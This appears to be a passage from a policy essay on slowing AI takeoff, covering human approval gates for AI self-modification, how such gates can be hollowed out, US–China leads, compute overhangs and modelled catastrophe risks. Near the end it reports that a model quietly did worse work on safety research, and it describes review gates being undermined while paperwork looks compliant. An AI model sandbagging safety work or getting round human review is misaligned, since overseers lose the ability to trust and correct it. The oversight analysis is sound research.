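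Carpenter revised the figures to 15% and 5% that summer. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's records had also missed many. The revised comparison covered 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 226 others, so the percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs with problems. A few errors in either direction could change the result considerably.

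The argument resumed four years later. With a longer run of data, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that decisions piled up just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. They suggested that the last stage of review suffered most, when the agency should be settling the warnings on the label and its plans for managing risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the analysis contained clear errors and omitted obvious confounding factors. After correcting for these, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. (Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency was partly defending its own record.)

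The study doesn't establish that deadlines made drugs less safe, because confounding is a serious worry. A drug with unclear evidence probably takes longer to review and is also more likely to cause problems later, even if the deadline doesn't affect anyone's judgement.

The claim that deadlines affected the timing of the agency's decisions is easier to believe. Even Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official who criticised the 2008 study, said that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. For an approval requirement meant to slow AI self-modification, this effect on timing matters more than the dispute over safety. When an agency must decide by a certain date, that date largely determines how long approval takes, even if the reviewers want more time.

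Carpenter and colleagues also explain why an agency might put meeting a deadline ahead of making a good decision. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and the punishment, such as a budget cut, comes quickly. The consequences of a poor decision are uncertain and hard to measure, and may take years to appear. An AI regulator would have the same incentive, probably with a company complaining every day that its competitors were getting ahead. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn proposed relying "more on staffing and less on deadlines," as quoted in Psychiatric Times. Extra staff would let more AI models through each year, but only after reviewers had finished examining them.

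### Whether a long queue means success

When a company complains that human approval is holding back its research, proponents can reply that if the rule is meant to slow AI self-improvement, the delay shows that it is working.

This is right as long as the approval process stays the same. But suppose the company doubles its reviewers, exempts half of its changes from review, halves the time spent on each review and puts five changes into every approval. The company could defend each step as good management. Together they multiply capacity by 40, from 100 changes a week to 4,000. If the number of changes the AI proposes has also grown fortyfold, the queue is no longer than it was when the rule began, and the company can truthfully say that people still approve everything that requires approval.

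Proponents can fairly object that most of the evidence comes from companies that use code review to find bugs and may relax it whenever they like. A law could specify how much human time each change must get and who may grant an exemption. An approval requirement can also last through decades of complaints about delay, as the FDA's has. Congress responded to those complaints by providing more money for reviewers and setting deadlines, but companies still needed approval to sell a drug.

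However, AI companies would have a stronger reason to resist than drug companies do. An approved drug doesn't usually make the next one arrive much sooner, so what companies lose by waiting stays roughly the same from year to year. In AI research, that loss could grow every few months. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate their work as fast as they can, even if developers see the loss of oversight as undesirable.

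Requiring approval for individual changes seems unlikely to hold back a fast takeoff unless the rule protects the time people spend on review as well as requiring their signature. An approval requirement for new models is easier to defend because it involves so few decisions.

### How to tell whether a gate is holding

A regulator would learn very little from the number of approvals, since it can stay the same while the changes grow. The number of hours people spend reviewing each month's worth of measured progress would be more informative. If total review hours stay flat while progress speeds up tenfold, each unit of progress gets a tenth as much human review as before.

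A rule that keeps 5% of the work at human speed limits research to 20 times its speed without AI. This limit also provides a direct test of compliance. A company whose research is going 30 times as fast as it did without AI has stopped following the rule, even if its paperwork is in order.

If the number of proposals is growing, a growing backlog is reassuring, and an empty queue would need an explanation. The company may have hired enough reviewers, but the regulator should check how many changes skipped human review, how large the approved changes were, and how long a person spent on each. These figures should cover the changes that contributed most to progress, since an average over thousands of trivial fixes could hide very brief reviews of the important ones.

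The company could test whether people still read what they approve by slipping known faults into a sample of changes and counting how many the reviewers catch. It would have to remove the faults before anyone used the code. It could also ask the person responsible for a change to explain it. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 49% of developers said authors were unable to explain their own changes more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said this happened less often.

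To check a waiting period, an auditor would compare when each model finished training with when it first worked on AI research, and track whether the improvement from one model to the next was growing. The auditor would need good records of what runs on the company's chips, but would not have to judge how carefully reviewers were reading.

Published figures on code review aren't yet enough to answer these questions. The share of Anthropic's code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. That is a good sign for code quality, but it doesn't measure how much time people spent on those changes.

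## Whether the delay lasts and what it is worth

Even an effective approval requirement delays only the companies subject to it. How long it delays dangerous AI worldwide depends on who else is building such AI and how fast everyone catches up once the requirement ends.

### One company's delay and the world's

Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and adopts a waiting period that sets it back five months. If the rival doesn't wait, it reaches the same capability three months after the leader would have, so the world gains only three months from the leader's five-month delay. A longer wait would set the leader back further without gaining the world any more time.

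Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses "burning a lead" to mean slowing down without falling behind. The delay can last only as long as the lead, which may be short if everyone is racing to build one. Carlsmith calls continuing to wait after the lead is gone "dropping out of the race." He sees decent reasons for a company to do that, such as refusing to risk destroying humanity itself, but the companies that stay in the race are still dangerous.

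A national rule holds back all of a country's companies, so the lead that matters is their lead over the best foreign company. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation, because governments already exist to solve coordination problems like this one. But the benefit of domestic regulation is limited if another country shows less restraint. A company might also move the restricted research to a data centre abroad, unless the law also applied there.

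A country can gain more time than its lead over its rivals only if they slow down too. Carlsmith thinks people may be too pessimistic when they describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, you have a reason to race, because winning lowers the chance of extinction from 60% to 50%. If the rival is waiting, racing raises it from 10% to 50%, and perhaps no prize is worth that. In that case, neither country has a reason to start racing while the other waits, so both waiting is as stable as both racing.

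*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes a prisoner's dilemma. In its example, a country values mutual restraint at 2.5 and a successful secret breakout at 3.2, assuming a 20% chance of catastrophe if one country advances alone. With Carlsmith's 50%, the same formula values the breakout at 1.7, and neither country would want to cheat. The breakout and mutual restraint are worth the same when the chance of catastrophe is 34%. The payoffs are invented, so the exact threshold means little, but governments' beliefs about the danger of racing alone could matter as much as inspections. As Carlsmith concedes, a government that thinks the danger is imaginary will race regardless.

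### How much slack the United States has

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because China makes much of its progress by using American algorithms and by *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and it would have less and less to copy once the US stopped.

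Gan puts this into a formula. Let G be the gap in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ (delta) the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying:

follower's speed = a + δG

When the leader halts, G shrinks and the copying slows down, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. If u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment of the halt (δG/a), then

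time to catch up = ln(1 + u) / δ

A follower that is six months behind needs 12 months only if copying provides about 80% of its progress at the start. The share would have to be 94% if the lead were four months, and 58% if it were eight. Nobody has measured these shares. They follow from the AI Futures Project's two estimates, which are judgements.

Parrack (2026) argues in the Forethought article *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the lead of a few months matters less than the US advantage in computing power, which is about nine to one. Other estimates are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the US 77% of total compute and China 12%, a ratio of just over six to one, while Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the advantage at tenfold and growing.

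Individual companies are closer together. Parrack gives one leading American lab about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Because research can't be spread perfectly over more chips, that might make the American lab's research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could match its rival's research speed with 29% of the compute it uses now, and use the rest for safety, security and customers. The cap that Larsen and Dean propose goes slightly further, cutting a company's capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 15%. If both labs now use the same share of their compute for research, the capped American lab would be about 10% slower than an uncapped Chinese one.

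The US could also run about nine times as many AI workers, even if its models were no better. Parrack calls this something of a floor. If China put half its compute into research and an American lab matched it, the US would have 17 times as much left over for other work. (That counts the matching once. If three American companies each did it, the ratio would be 15.)

Parrack also suggests that pacing may not slow companies down at all. OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, which a steadier pace might have prevented. This is a fair argument for being careful but an odd one for a brake, because an approval requirement that didn't slow American companies at all couldn't slow an intelligence explosion either.

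The two cases for American slack rest on very different estimates of China's research speed. Gan's calibration to the AI Futures Project's figures implies that, at equal capability, China's own research runs at 13% of the American speed, while Parrack's figure implies 53%. Gan also models speeds on either side of 53%, adjusting the amount of copying so that the follower stays six months behind until the leader halts. The follower then catches up in 7.6 months at 42% of the American speed and in six months at 71%. So if Parrack is right about research speed, China would probably catch up about seven months into a complete American halt, not a year. This doesn't undermine Parrack's own proposal, which slows research without stopping it, but a supporter of a year-long pause shouldn't rely on both estimates.

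#### Three objections to the compute argument

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the US couldn't. The nine-to-one ratio compares countries, but American companies compete and keep their chips separate. A Chinese project that combined four labs of the size Parrack describes would have more compute than the leading American lab. The US would still have far more chips in total, but competition law and commercial rivalry make it harder to pool them.

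Export controls might also fail. If China doubled its compute, the American lab's research would be about 1.3 times as fast as its rival's instead of 1.9 times, so the lab would have a much smaller advantage to give up. Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028 that depend largely on export controls. In one, the US tightens its controls on chips and disrupts distillation, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, the US leaves the loopholes open and Chinese firms quickly exploit them. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures, though that doesn't make the scenarios wrong.

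The remaining objection is that the US might lose its lead by accident. The AI Futures Project answers that American companies can speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. But someone would have to notice in time, and a Chinese lab's best model may be unreleased. In Gan's model, American frontier labs that spent 5% of their compute on capabilities and 25% on safety would always be at least 4.5 months from being caught. With 0.85% on capabilities, they would barely stay ahead, and by the end they would have no time to respond.

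Better figures for China's compute and the number of chips its largest project can use would settle much of this. The speed of Chinese research without American help matters more but is harder to determine.

### If followers are copying the leader

A national delay may slow AI development abroad even without a treaty. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. mtslive takes this argument furthest in *America First*, suggesting that pacing American models alone might be nearly as effective as a global agreement and much faster to arrange. On this view, "race" is a misleading word, because a company that advances by copying can't easily overtake the one it copies.

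The post describes this as speculation with little evidence. It also notes that Chinese labs pioneered several techniques that American labs now use, so they can do more than copy.

How much a gate slows distillation depends on what it covers. Companies distil models they have access to, which are mostly public ones. A wait before internal research doesn't reduce the supply of public models unless it also delays the next release. Patel's proposal would require a company to deploy a model publicly for 90 days before using it to build a successor, which would give foreign rivals a chance to learn from the model before its developer could. That is a drawback of a rule that would otherwise be good for openness.

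Theft is a different problem because even unreleased models can be stolen. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight, and sees time to improve security as one of the main benefits of pacing. The AI Futures Project thinks that a slowdown combined with a rapid effort to improve security could leave the US with a larger lead at superhuman levels. In Gan's model, the follower catches up in 12 months, or about 15 if the rate of copying is halved. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds only a month and a half.

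mtslive proposes measuring what share of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models. Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models is a small natural experiment. If Chinese labs depend heavily on Claude's outputs, their progress should slow in the following months, although they can switch to other American models and it would be hard to rule out other causes.

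### When the time comes back

During a delay, the overhang of untried software improvements, new chips and training data grows. felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* calls the burst of progress that follows a snapback. When the restriction ends, the same money buys a much larger training run with much better methods.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out how much time the growth in chips gives back. In the paper's scenario, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, from the full automation of software engineering to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. Suppose a company stops capabilities research in month z for d months and then resumes with all its new chips. A milestone that it would have reached in month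 t₀ now arrives in month t, where

2^(t/12) = 2^(t₀/12) + 2^(z/12) × (2^(d/12) − 1)

With a 12-month pause at the very start, takeoff ends in month 23. It would end in month 30 if the full delay lasted, so nearly seven of the 12 months are lost. The company also crosses the upper half of the capability range in 2.1 months instead of 2.9, and Gan places three-quarters of the danger in that half. The pause therefore delays the end of takeoff by about five months but takes most of a month from the period where time is shortest.

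felipecalerof makes the same complaint about a six-month pause on large training runs. A pause that ends before the critical period moves the curve to the right without stretching it, so nobody gets longer to work with the models that matter. The snapback can even make that period shorter, particularly if the pause was long or ended just beforehand.

A pause halfway up the range, in month 15, produces a more lasting delay. Takeoff then ends in month 28.6. It makes up only 1.4 of the 12 lost months because little of it remains after the pause.

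A cap on the share of compute used for research can also make the delay last. After a year, the company in Gan's scenario has four times as much compute, so 12.5% of it can do the research that used to take 50%. If the company stays at 12.5%, it follows its original path exactly 12 months late. This is a good reason to follow any pause with such a cap.

Companies can use new ideas and data to make up more of the lost time than the formula suggests, because it counts only chips and assumes that research stops. The AI Futures Project warns that companies could stockpile data during a pause while their staff kept making models cheaper to run.

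An approval queue stores up changes in much the same way. In the earlier example, where a company's AI submits 150 changes a week and its reviewers approve 100, 2,600 changes are waiting after a year. If the government repealed the rule, the company could adopt all of them at once, as many as its reviewers would approve in half a year.

A waiting period creates much less of a backlog, because the company keeps all its chips busy with older models and starts using each new model when its wait ends. If a 60-day waiting requirement were lifted tomorrow, researchers would get the latest models up to 60 days early. They wouldn't get back the research that better models would have done during earlier waits, so most of the delay should last.

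#### Pressure on the rule itself

An overhang also makes a restriction harder to enforce. As chips and methods improve, more companies and countries can afford to build what the rule forbids, and each would gain more from building it.

Gan calculates how this affects an agreement between two countries that both stop capabilities research. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. That falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two, although neither country's models have changed. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, the monitoring stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

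Those dates come from invented payoffs, but with almost any payoffs they would come earlier if chips kept accumulating. A halt lasting decades, which Scher and colleagues think may be necessary, would have to control chips too, as their proposal does. felipecalerof mentions a more hopeful possibility, that progress reaches natural limits during a long slowdown and the overhang disappears.

Anthropic could learn something about the size of an overhang from its own pretraining delay. Before training resumes, it could record how capable it expected the model to be on the original schedule, then compare that with the result. If the model arrived six weeks late but was better than planned by six weeks' worth of progress, the delay would have gained almost nothing.

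### Whether late time is worth more than early time

The AI Futures Project prefers delay late in takeoff, when haste is more dangerous and AIs can help with alignment. felipecalerof adds that researchers can study a danger better when they have models close to it, but warns that staying at that stage without doing useful work could make things worse by giving thieves more time to steal the models.

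Gan's model puts numbers on the contrast between a deployment lag, which adds more of its time late, and a constant compute cap, which adds most of it early. Gan sets both rules so that they use up about a year of lead. The cap holds capabilities research to 7.7% of compute, down from 50%, and the deployment lag restricts researchers to models from 21 months earlier. Solving Gan's equations gives the following times:

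| Rule | Months in lower half of capability range | Months in upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 15.1 | 2.9 |
| Compute cap of 7.7% | 26.2 | 3.8 |
| 21-month deployment lag | 22.5 | 7.6 |

Of the cap's 12 extra months, 11 come in the lower half. The lag adds nearly five months to the upper half, more than doubling it. (No one has proposed a lag of 21 months. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would add less, and a 14-day wait very little.)

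Gan nevertheless finds that early time is usually worth more. The value of a one-month pause is roughly

m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of standing still for a month with the current model in use. At the start of takeoff, nearly all the danger lies ahead and the model is fairly harmless, so the month is worth a lot. By month 16 about two-thirds of the danger still lies ahead, but the current model is so dangerous that a further month with it in use, at the usual safety effort, adds more risk than the new knowledge removes. A 12-month pause at the very start, with the research compute moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

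The best time to pause depends on whether early research stays useful. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, and half of what people learn at the start is useless by then, the best time moves to month nine. Waiting until then leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing at once.

The comparison seems biased towards early time because Gan's main scenario assumes that stronger AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast and safety research no faster. Someone who expects AIs to do most of the alignment work would expect both to speed up, probably by more than a factor of three. The Claude agents' results on supervising stronger models didn't transfer cleanly to production, which also suggests that early knowledge may not last. The AI Futures Project's view looks more plausible than Gan's baseline, though not by enough to justify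 turning down early time when it is available.

Companies could narrow this disagreement with experiments. They could take safety methods developed on last year's models, apply them unchanged to this year's, and publish how much of the benefit remained. They could also give the same alignment problems to teams using older and newer models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on some safety research, which suggests that a more capable assistant isn't always more useful.

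#### A rival can make late time dangerous

Delay that comes late has a further problem if only one country slows down. In Gan's simulation, the American deployment lag lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 68% when the US is considered alone, but raises the global chance from 80% to 87% when the model includes a Chinese frontier that races at full speed throughout. The US slows down most when models are most capable, so China nearly catches up at that point and two dangerous programmes run side by side. A rule that holds research at 5% of compute and raises safety's share to 25% cuts the global chance to 41%, and a 12-month American pause with extra safety research cuts it to 29%.

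These figures assume that the danger ends for everyone once the first country finishes, perhaps because it uses its AI to stop the other. If both programmes stay dangerous until they finish, the chance of catastrophe is 99% with racing and 97% with the lag, so the lag no longer does harm, but even the pause leaves a 94% chance. Gan also assumes that China's safety research is half as productive as America's and that China never slows down in response. The result is more a reason for care with a long national gate than a case against Amodei's 60 to 90 days, which would use up much less of the lead.

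### What the risk figures rest on

The AI Futures Project estimates the risk at 75% at full speed and 40% with risk-based regulation. These figures are judgements, given "for the sake of example", and the project says it is highly uncertain. Its ceiling of 1% per company per month does little to limit total risk without a time limit. Three companies at that ceiling would reach a total risk of about 42% in 18 months. If the regulation stretched takeoff to 30 months, the same ceiling would allow 60%, and keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly limit of just under 0.6% per company.

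The 75% and 40% risk figures are inputs to Gan's models. The productivity of safety research is set so that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. Because the models assume that a delay reduces risk, they can't confirm that it does. Given that assumption, they are useful for comparing ways to use a delay.

In Gan's model of safety compute, a company starts with 50% of its compute on capabilities, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. Half of its safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling that share speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, a plan that takes the extra safety compute from customers lowers it to 51%. This plan puts more than a third of all compute into safety at first and returns to 5% by the middle of the capability range. Using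 the same amount of extra compute at a constant rate lowers the chance only to 58%. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the front-loaded plan lowers it to 14%.

The first month of delay in Gan's scenario lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points, or a little under two if the full-speed risk is 25%. Either reduction would easily outweigh the lives lost to slower medicine, even if only a small part of the risk were a risk of extinction. But if safety research achieves nothing, the compute cap raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points and the lag raises it by 16.8, because the company spends longer with dangerous models and learns nothing from the extra time. An early pause still helps slightly in that case, because the company's extra chips later let it move through the dangerous levels faster. That result depends on the assumption that moving twice as fast is only twice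 as dangerous per month, which people who worry about overhangs would reject.

The most important unknown is therefore how much a month of research reduces the risk of catastrophe, which nobody has measured. A company could get a partial measure by planting hidden misbehaviour in a series of test models, giving some teams one month to find and remove it and others three, and comparing the results. If the teams with three months did little better, the case for a longer wait would be much weaker.
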